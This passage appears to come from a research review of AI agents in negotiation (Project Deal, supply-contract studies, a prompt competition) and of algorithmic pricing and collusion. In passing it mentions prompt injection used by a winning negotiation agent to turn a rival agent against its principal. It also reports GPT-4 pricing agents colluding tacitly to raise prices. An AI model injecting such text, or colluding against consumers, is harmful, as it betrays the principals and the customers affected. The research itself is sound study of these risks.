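People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and most of their proposals would have made them money. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted these proposals. GPT-4o also often committed its chips early and then didn't have them when a better trade came up. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they still earned the most.

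Qian and colleagues suggest that the models' generosity comes from training on cooperative conversations, a lack of feedback about results during the game, and a learned tendency to avoid unequal outcomes, but they did not test these explanations. A second set of instructions, which had the models draft several proposals and choose the best, made little difference.

They warn that a harder bargainer could exploit such a model. That would be a problem for anyone who sends an agent like GPT-4o to shop for them. The Bayesian agent may not do as well against people as it did against other Bayesian agents, which accept any trade that gains them a cent. People refuse trades that seem unfair, as they did in Osaka.

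### Supply contracts

Some of the experiments closest to business use involve suppliers and retailers. In *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, people playing retailers negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with language models playing suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The models got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides were limited to structured offers.

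Both conditions plausibly make the retailer's task harder. A retailer who must pay for stock before knowing how much she will sell has to account for uncertain demand when she judges each price. If she can send only numbers, she cannot explain that risk, ask about the supplier's costs or appeal to fairness. If this is why the models did better, conversation protects people in some negotiations, contrary to the common worry that a fluent chatbot will talk them into a bad deal. Confirming this would require a record of how retailers made their decisions.

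*Talking terms* put language models on both sides of a supply negotiation and compared them with people in an earlier study. The models were more inclined to reach agreement, which raised the total surplus but may have divided it less equally. Making the agents believe that the supplier's costs were higher than they were could improve the supplier's result at the retailer's expense. A firm might therefore get around rules against lying by giving its own sales agent a false cost figure, which the agent would then defend in good faith, even under strict instructions to be honest.

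### Why models concede in some studies and claim more in others

The studies disagree partly because they judge results by different standards. GPT-5 left students with 39.7% of the surplus in the property sale, which looks like a win for the AI because the natural comparison is an even split. GPT-5.4 offered people in Osaka 40%, but this looks like restraint because, as first player, it had a much stronger position, and people in that position offered other people about the same.

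What each side could see may matter more. A player in Osaka knew she was getting 40 points out of 100, and could refuse out of anger. A student who gained $75,000 from the property sale did not know the buyer had gained $125,000. If an agent is cautious because it expects people to reject unequal deals, it can claim more when they cannot see the inequality, as shoppers usually cannot. None of these experiments tested this by showing the split to some people and hiding it from others.

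The studies also gave their models different instructions. GPT-5.4 received only the rules, and Qian and colleagues gave their models simple prompts based on the instructions for people. In the property sale, GPT-5 played a buyer who wanted a low price, and half the time it also received explicit advice on tactics. That advice had little measurable effect on its share, so the choice of prompt cannot explain all the differences in results. But giving an agent a clear goal may change its behaviour more than giving it advice on tactics.

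The models' age may explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave so much away, since both were already old when the trading study appeared. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply negotiations among nine models and found that more capable models created more value. However, a model that creates more value does not necessarily claim more for itself. GPT-5.2 claimed less than the older GPT-5 in the contractor exercise, and the even newer GPT-5.4 settled for 60 points out of 100 in a game where a ruthless player could have demanded 84.

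How well a generous model does also depends on its opponent. When it trades with copies of itself, it receives generous offers in return, so it loses little by conceding. It would lose a lot by making the same concessions to a Bayesian agent. Against people, it might lose a little or a lot, depending on whether they return the favour or take advantage. The trading study doesn't show which, because it never mixed the groups.

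The results show no clear pattern based on whether the parties write messages or only exchange numbers. GPT-5 did well in free conversation about a property, GPT-5.4 did not exploit people in a numbers-only game, and the suppliers in Chen and Huang's study gained most without conversation. The number of terms under negotiation does not explain the results either. Claude Opus 4.5 was strong with several terms and weak with one, while GPT-5 had its largest lead when only price was negotiated.

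All these agents were close to off-the-shelf. Fu and colleagues point out that commercial negotiators, unlike theirs, are often carefully tuned to a goal. A retailer that handles thousands of negotiations a day can try different instructions on different customers, measure the profit from each and keep the most profitable ones. Even a model that offers 40 points by default could end up offering much less wherever customers accept it.

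## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

A shopper facing a well-tuned sales agent could have her own agent bargain with it. Neither agent gets tired or takes offence, so the result depends on which one bargains better, and she may have no way of knowing which that is. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 help estimate how much she loses if hers is weaker.

### A market run by agents

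The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

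Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees carried out the deals from only one market, which used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. Employees did not learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey. Since the deals in the other three markets were not carried out, no employee lost money by having Haiku.

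Every market offered the same goods, so Anthropic could compare what the same item sold for with different agents. Across 782 deals, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. The average price was about $20, so each difference is roughly an eighth of the price. A person who sold three items and bought three would have been about $15 worse off with Haiku. Judging by the p-values Anthropic reports, however, the seller's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 cents to $5, and the buyer's saving from about 50 cents to $4.40.

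The loss can be much larger as a share of the surplus. If a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $25, a $2.68 change in the price shifts 27% of the $10 surplus from one to the other.

Some price gaps were far wider than the average. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65.

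Anthropic also compared average prices without matching the items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers on the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the agents traded. Even the matched estimates may exaggerate the difference in haggling skill, because the agents chose whom to deal with. An Opus agent that found a more eager buyer would get a better price without bargaining any harder, though the person it represented would still earn more.

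Missed deals may have cost people more than bad prices did. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, and the average participant made only five or six per market. A buyer who overpays by $2.45 still keeps some of the gain that she would lose entirely by missing the deal. But Opus agents may have won some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The comparison therefore measures how far people with Haiku fell behind people with Opus in the same market. Their loss might have been smaller relative to what they would have earned in a market where everyone had Haiku.

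### Worse deals that seemed just as fair

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Such averages can hide disagreement, since a deal that seems unfair to the buyer cancels out one that seems unfair to the seller. Satisfaction ratings, which do not have this problem, were about 0.2 points higher for deals made by Opus on another seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

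The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred Opus, and the data are compatible with a true share preferring Opus of anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. On the other hand, these participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary customer sees only her own deal, so she has much less chance of noticing that a better agent would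 have saved her money.

Some participants may have noticed the prices but cared more about the goods. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which is a bigger mistake than paying $2.45 too much for something useful.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic gave them the money they spent and did not try to make the market competitive, so a profit-seeking seller might exploit a weak agent more thoroughly. Anthropic also charges more for Opus than for Haiku and has an interest in showing that the better model is worth the higher price. The random assignment still makes it likely that Opus got this group better prices.

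Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun, Nian, South, Pentland and Pei reached similar conclusions in 2025 about how a model's size affects its bargaining. Liang and Xu, whose supply negotiations are the largest test of unequal agents described here, cite the same work as a warning that agents can behave erratically and lose money for the consumers they represent.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

People who cannot afford the best model might hope to make up for it with good instructions. Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to start with very low offers and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude identify these participants from their interviews, then compared their results with everyone else's.

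| | Opus instead of Haiku | Instructions to bargain hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points | +5.2 points |
| Price the seller received | +$2.68* | +$0.95 |
| Price the buyer paid | −$2.45* | +$0.56 |

*Estimates from Project Deal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The $0.95 allows for the asking prices that sellers set.*

None of the effects of hard bargaining was statistically significant. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Those sellers may have owned more valuable items or been more ambitious.

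Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate for aggressive buyers is so imprecise that they could have paid up to about $3.30 less than other buyers, which would be a bigger saving than from having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed from the rest in what they wanted to buy.

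Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), was better suited to this question. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and haggled over them on a trading floor, so that everyone could take home something they would enjoy. Anthropic afterwards reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Because Anthropic varied the instructions itself, the result cannot simply reflect which people like to haggle.

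In both experiments, a better model helped agents more than better instructions did, at least among versions of Claude. Instructions may still have an effect. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings in Project Deal are somewhat at odds with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that agents' results depended on who instructed them and how.

The market in Project Swap fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, though they traded well on what they did know. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how well each agent could predict the ranking from the chat. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and perhaps it is, but random guessing would get 50%. For books or second-hand goods, where tastes differ widely, a longer interview might help a person more than a stronger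 negotiator would.

### A competition between instructions

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held the model fixed and varied only the instructions. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries, with varying experience of negotiation and computing, to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The competitors practised on the sale of a used lamp, then had their agents negotiate over a used table without knowing the case in advance. For the final round, they had five days to improve their instructions using a practice version of a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant.

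Every agent then negotiated with every other in three scenarios, about 120,000 times in all. The scenarios were the sale of a chair, where only the price was negotiable, and a tenancy and a job offer, each with several terms. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, the impression they left on the other side and how quickly they reached a deal. A later version of the study, which Liang and Xu cite, covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 competitors.

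The researchers measured warmth by having GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on friendliness, empathy and understanding the other side's needs. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in all three settings and left a better impression. In the negotiations with several terms, they also created more value and earned more for themselves.

When they reached a deal, however, warm agents claimed less than cold ones, and agents with more dominant instructions claimed more. A warm agent can still gain more overall if it reaches more deals. For example, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus each time averages 40.5% of the surplus over many negotiations of the same size. A cold agent that reaches a deal in 70% and takes 55% averages 38.5%. A shopper who can try several other sellers can risk the cold agent's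 more frequent failures, but someone who must rent a flat this week probably cannot.

Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they reached agreement in difficult negotiations that cold agents abandoned. Those deals would tend to have little to share out, so they would lower the average even if warm agents conceded no more than cold ones.

It is also unclear whether warmth caused the better results. People who thought about the other side's feelings may have prepared more carefully in general, and the researchers' calculation accounted only for warmth and dominance. The winning agent combined traditional negotiation preparation with methods specific to AI. Some of those methods have no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which one side's message contains text meant to make the other side's agent act against its principal's wishes.

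Instructions may only seem to matter more here than in Project Deal because 120,000 negotiations can reveal effects that 782 deals cannot. The competitors also wrote their instructions to win prizes, whereas one employee in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The choice of model may also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini may depend on advice that a stronger model does not need. In PieArena, planning tools mostly helped the weaker models.

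### Supply contracts between unequal agents

Both of Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models. Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations, using a problem for which they could calculate how perfectly rational players would behave.

A buyer orders stock from a seller and resells it. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and resells for 60. The buyer knows whether demand is high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. The best order is 80 units if demand is high, for a surplus of about 2,160, and 40 units if it is low, for a surplus of about 960. A buyer who expects high demand therefore has a reason to claim it is low, since a seller who believes her will ask for less.

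Rational players would settle this in an average of 1.25 rounds. If the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts it, while a buyer with low demand reveals her demand by making a counter-offer, which the seller accepts. If the buyer goes first, her offer reveals her demand and they agree at once.

Liang and Xu tested a flagship language model, a mid-tier one and an older or smaller "baseline" one from each company. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the models took 2.98 rounds on average, reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before counting any loss from delay.

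| | Reached a deal | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Accepted a deal at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

*The flagships are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The baseline models are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.*

The last column matters most to anyone with a cheap agent. In almost a fifth of negotiations between baseline models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, despite instructions to refuse such offers. This mistake is easy to make. For example, a buyer with low demand who orders 60 units at 41 each might think she has a good price, since they resell for 60. But she will sell only about 40 of them, for about 2,395, after paying 2,460.

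A person whose agent makes this mistake ends up worse off than with no deal, so she loses the protection that refusing a deal normally gives her. Each model was bargaining with a copy of itself that had not set out to exploit it, and a seller that looked for such mistakes would presumably find more. The mistakes are easy to prevent where someone can calculate the profit, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check before a weak model signs anything. A shopper's agent is harder to check because nobody has written down what a sofa is worth to the shopper.

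The study's estimate that delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible surplus depends on an assumed loss of value per round, which was stated in each agent's instructions. If both sides keep 90% of the value from one round to the next, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. By this measure, the quick Gemini 2.5 Flash retained 79% of the possible surplus and the slow Qwen3-Max only 51%. Liang and Xu describe the figures as a stress test, since a real round between two agents takes seconds. Two extra rounds would make almost no difference to a shopper, but could lose a firm substantial value if a manager has to approve every offer.

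Using a weaker agent can hurt a seller much more than a buyer. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, the buyer took 37.9% of the surplus. Replacing the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced this to 35.2%, a loss of less than three points. Swapping the two models' roles raised the buyer's share by about 17 points, which implies that a GPT-5.2 buyer took roughly 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. The weaker model therefore reduced a seller's share by about 14 points, about five times as much as it reduced a buyer's.

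Across companies, a model's general ability did not predict whether it would win. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max was among the best at creating value, but as a seller against the other two companies' flagship models it kept only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. A firm that chose its sales agent from a ranking of general ability could therefore do badly.

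Project Deal is therefore a limited guide for shoppers. People got better prices with Opus than with Haiku when the other agents were also versions of Claude. The experiment did not test whether the same upgrade would help against another company's sales agent, and Liang and Xu did not include Claude in their tests. Companies also keep replacing their models, so a weakness such as Qwen3-Max's generosity as a seller may disappear with the next version.

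### Patience as an instruction

Liang and Xu also tested whether being more patient gets an agent a better deal, as it does in Rubinstein's bargaining model, when the agents' instructions state how patient each side is. In one of the four combinations they used, both sides kept 90% of a deal's value from round to round. In the other three, one side kept only 70% or 40%.

These patience figures explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. The first offer, the level of demand and the model's ability together explained the other 10%. Patience explained so much partly because the combinations tested were so far apart. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes that both sides know the demand, predicts that a buyer who keeps 40% of the value each round would get about 11% of the surplus from a seller who keeps 90%, and about 89% if the figures were reversed. Smaller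 differences in patience would have explained less, so the 90% does not measure how much patience matters in ordinary deals, but it does show that agents respond strongly to a number in their instructions.

A firm that badly needs a contract signed this week can tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait for months. Liang and Xu point out that delegation separates the principal's real cost of delay from the patience its agent shows, while bargaining theory treats the two as one. They found that choosing the agent's patience well could raise the principal's earnings, although the best setting varied with the model and its role.

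The experiment probably overstates how well this trick would work in practice. Both agents received both patience figures as facts, whereas a real counterparty would hear only a claim and could doubt it. Feigning patience can also backfire if talks drag on and the delay really is expensive. Still, a firm can try it for free. A shopper is more likely to make the mistake of sounding impatient. If she tells her agent that she needs a car by Monday, the agent may concede too quickly, even if it never mentions the deadline to the seller.

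The same number could explain why telling agents to bargain aggressively had so little effect in Project Deal. An instruction to drive a hard bargain mainly affects tone, while a limit, an asking price or a cost of delay changes which offers are worth accepting. This explanation fits the evidence from Anthropic and from Liang and Xu reasonably well, but it fits the competition less well, because warmth is also a matter of tone and was associated with clear differences in results there.

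### Sellers trained for profit

All of these agents were general-purpose models following written instructions. A seller could instead train its agent by reinforcement learning, with the profit from each negotiation as the reward, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained the trustee in their trust game. Training the agent against the baseline models would strongly reward it for finding the contracts that those models wrongly accept, because each such contract earns the seller more than the entire surplus.

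Such a seller might also do badly outside its training, as one of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries did. An agent trained to beat today's shopping agents could lose much of its advantage when developers update those agents, or when it meets a human customer. Until someone tests trained sellers against a variety of buyers, the gap between Opus and Haiku is best read as the effect of unequal ability between agents not trained to exploit each other.

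### People who bargain for themselves

None of these results shows how well a person would bargain without an agent. Project Deal compared Opus with Haiku, and an employee haggling for herself might have done better than Opus or worse than Haiku. She would have known what her ruby was worth to her and which snowboard she already owned. She might also have felt awkward about asking a colleague for another $5, or stopped long before her agent did because she lost interest.

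People may also refuse deals that agents would accept. Some people did so in Osaka, while Liang and Xu's models agreed almost every time. A seller's agent that has learned to bargain with software that readily accepts offers may therefore demand too much from people and lose sales that a less demanding agent would make.

The competition came closest to linking how agents bargain with each other to how they bargain with people. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the competitors' agents, and had recorded 1,550 of these negotiations at the time of their report. That was about six per agent, and they estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100. The early results suggest that agents rated well by other agents will often be rated well by people too, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of ratings. The ratings don't show whether people also concede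 as much to an agent as other agents do.

Anthropic's experiment could show how much an agent is worth to its user, and how much of that value the user loses by sending the weaker agent, if a third of the participants haggled for themselves over the same goods and with the same limits. It would also have to measure the time users save, because even a poor agent may be worth using if it spares someone an afternoon of haggling over a $12 item.

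## Pricing and negotiation systems already in use

Most people who deal with a firm's software see a price and never bargain over it. Their main protection is that another seller may charge less. Pricing software can weaken that protection, without exploiting any mistake by the customer, if it stops sellers from undercutting each other. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

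### High prices without an agreement

A seller that cuts its price wins customers from its rival. If the rival then cuts its price too, both have about as many customers as before but earn less from each. Sellers who expect this may keep prices high without ever discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. It resembles cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that customers pay higher prices as a result. Competition authorities usually pursue explicit agreements, so most tacit collusion goes unchallenged.

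Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude without being told to. They simulated two firms with similar but not identical products. If each unit costs $1 to supply, ordinary competition leads to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about $1.92. Each program started with no knowledge of demand or of its rival. In every round, it chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the two prices from the round before.

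The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates, *Q*, of the long-run profit from charging a given price after a given pair of previous prices. With 15 prices and 225 possible pairs, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (π + δ*V*).

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, *V* is its highest estimate for its current situation, and δ is the discount factor on future profit, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. The weight on new information, α, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. They still choose at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% of the time after a million.

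Almost every pair settled into a stable pattern with prices above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the profit firms would earn under competition and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, their profit gain averaged 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings.

To rule out the possibility that prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for one round. Suppose both had settled on $1.78, a common outcome, and one drops to $1.60. By the paper's demand formula, it earns about 10% more in that round. In the next round, the rival cuts its own price to about $1.54. The first program, now free to choose again, does much the same, and each earns about 23% less than before the cut. They then raise their prices step by step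 and usually return to the original level within five to seven rounds. On average, such cuts lowered the total profit of the program that made them by 3% to 4%, and more than 95% of the cuts were unprofitable.

The programs also set almost competitive prices when punishment could not work, either because they had no memory or because they gave little weight to future profits. Other changes reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it.

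| Simulated market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Two sellers, demand varies unpredictably | 70–80% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two sellers with little interest in future profits (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

*Results from Calvano and colleagues. Because the programs could choose only from fixed prices, a gain of up to about 12% is compatible with competitive pricing.*

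A cleverer rival could not have done much better against the finished programs. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not doing so. Customers can buy less, but they are not players in this game and cannot retaliate against a program that tracks only its rival's prices.

### Slow learning and fragile results

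The main objection is how long the programs take to learn. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn live in a real market. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what it learned would not carry over. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

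Newer learning methods reach collusive prices faster but less reliably. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced method in a similar two-firm market, and the programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. However, the programs learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

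Whether pricing programs collude also depends on the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they kept experimenting enough. Both firms in these simulations usually run the same type of program, and coordination may be harder between different types.

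However, a firm could program its software to collude rather than wait for it to learn how. The rule that emerges in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* is to charge the monopoly price while the other firm does, and to punish a price cut for one round. A programmer could write that in a few lines, but it would work only if the rival's software or manager responded in the right way.

Language models already have general knowledge of business, so they may not need long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Nobody told the copies to collude, and they could not communicate with each other. Within 300 rounds, less than a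 year of daily price changes, they were charging well above the competitive price.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. All the copies had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but prices were higher when the instructions also warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The models' notes mentioned wanting to avoid price wars, and Fish and colleagues found that this concern contributed to the high prices. The sensitivity to wording makes the result fragile, but it is also worrying, because a manager could raise prices across a market by adding a harmless-looking sentence, without ever intending to collude. GPT-4 is now old, and a simulated market with two identical sellers is much simpler than a real one.

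Shoppers who use their own AI agents could face a related problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of language model shopping agents. Consumers lose out even though the platform and the sellers have made no agreement.

### German petrol stations

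The best field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations in Germany, where the software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how a station priced, such as more frequent price changes or quicker reactions to rivals, and treated stations with such a shift as adopters. Most of the shifts happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

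Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station that expects less competition might invest in new software and also raise its prices, without the software causing the increase. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt. A headquarters that buys software for its whole network is presumably not responding to competition near any one station.

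Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software simply helped stations predict demand, the lone stations should have gained as well. Results from markets with exactly two stations also suggest that the software did more than predict demand. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when one of the two stations adopted the software, and a 28% increase when both did.

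A 28% increase in margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station keeps 8 cents of a €1.40 litre, its margin rises by about 2 cents and the price by 1.6%. A driver would barely notice, but the extra cents add up to a considerable amount over millions of fill-ups.

The study does not show how the software produced this effect. Programs that learned to punish price cuts could explain it, but so could programs that quickly match a rival's price, since a price cut attracts few customers if the rival matches it within minutes. Two stations might also have bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, discuss the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub connecting the firms that adopt its software. Whichever explanation is right, drivers lose the benefit of competition between the two stations.

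### Rental software

Software for setting rents is the best-known case of a possible hub. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The complaint alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that the software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of recent private data.

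This differs from the simulations, where each program had to learn about its rival from public prices. Landlords who share data through one supplier can learn what the others are doing without a punishment scheme. Their software may also have legitimate uses. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings with such software respond more to the market, raising rents faster in good times and cutting them faster in bad ones. But their statistical test favoured coordination over independent pricing, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at about $70 in December 2024.

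Both estimates depend on a model of the rents landlords would have charged if they had priced independently, since nobody can observe those rents. The gap between the estimates shows how much the choice of model matters. If the estimates are right, tenants lose because fewer landlords will undercut the recommended rent, not because a program outwits them individually.

### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing can help or hurt customers, depending on what the seller knows. Critics call it surveillance pricing when it relies on personal data. To prove that it happens, an investigator must show that prices differ between people for the same item at the same time, and that the differences result from personal data rather than chance, location or stock. The investigator must also show that the seller uses the data to estimate what each person would pay, rather than, say, to give every new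 customer the same discount.

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued orders for information to eight companies that supply or advise on pricing tools. Its staff published early findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software company Revionics. The FTC (2025) described tools that recommend prices, sort customers into groups, or decide which products a customer sees first. These tools can use data ranging from a customer's location and past purchases to their mouse movements. Some can update prices by the minute.

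In the report's examples, a shop might show a new parent expensive baby thermometers first, or infer from an order for fast delivery of infant formula that the customer is rushed and cares less about price. A betting site might notice a visitor's cursor moving towards the button that closes the page and respond with a pop-up about popular sporting events. The thermometer example involves no personalised prices. Everyone could pay the same for each thermometer, and the parent would still spend more because the cheap ones were further down the page. The chatbots in the ebook experiment similarly steered readers without changing any prices.

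But these examples only illustrated what the tools could do. The law firm BCLP noted in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that they were "solely hypothetical". Some of the companies also objected to having their tools described as a way to set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), then a commissioner in the minority at the FTC, complained in a dissenting statement that the agency had rushed out the findings after receiving documents for only a couple of months. The staff also presented the findings as preliminary. The report is therefore good evidence that the tools exist but weak evidence of how often shops use them against customers.

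By 2026 the issue had attracted attention from both parties in Congress, but this had produced little data. Hepner (2026), testifying to a Senate subcommittee in August, drew on the FTC's own examples of rushed delivery and betting pop-ups. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking in March, and reported in September that consumers often cannot tell whether personal data affected a price. It added that several of the companies it approached own patents on technology for tracking customers' behaviour. The patents show that these companies have considered such methods, but not that they use them.

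On October 28 the FTC (2026), now with Ferguson as chairman, opened a new inquiry and ordered nine large companies to provide detailed information. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) names Delta, Uber and Walmart among them. The earlier study questioned the makers of the tools, while this one questions companies that sell to the public and can say what data their prices depend on. In late 2026 the agency was still trying to find out whether these companies do what the hypothetical examples describe.

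### Instacart's price tests

The clearest public demonstration that people see different prices came from tests of Instacart, a large US grocery delivery company. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), two advocacy groups and the nonprofit Consumer Reports recruited 437 people in September 2025. In each of five tests, participants put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use 193 of their submissions.

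About three quarters of the items had more than one price, with the highest price on average 13% above the lowest, and in a few cases 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. An identical basket in Seattle cost some people $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93. Everyone shopped at the same time and chose to collect the order or have it sent to the same address, so delivery costs and changes in stock can't easily explain the gaps.

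The researchers then checked whether age, race, sex, income or previous use of Instacart predicted who paid more, and found no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data in these tests, but does not prove it. With fewer than 40 usable carts per shop on average, the tests could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the three Safeway shops. The Instacart study shows that prices differed between people, but offers no evidence that software had predicted what each of them would pay.

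Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The family would lose that much only if it got the higher prices every week. If Instacart really assigned prices at random and reassigned them from time to time, most families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less, and much of the difference would cancel out.

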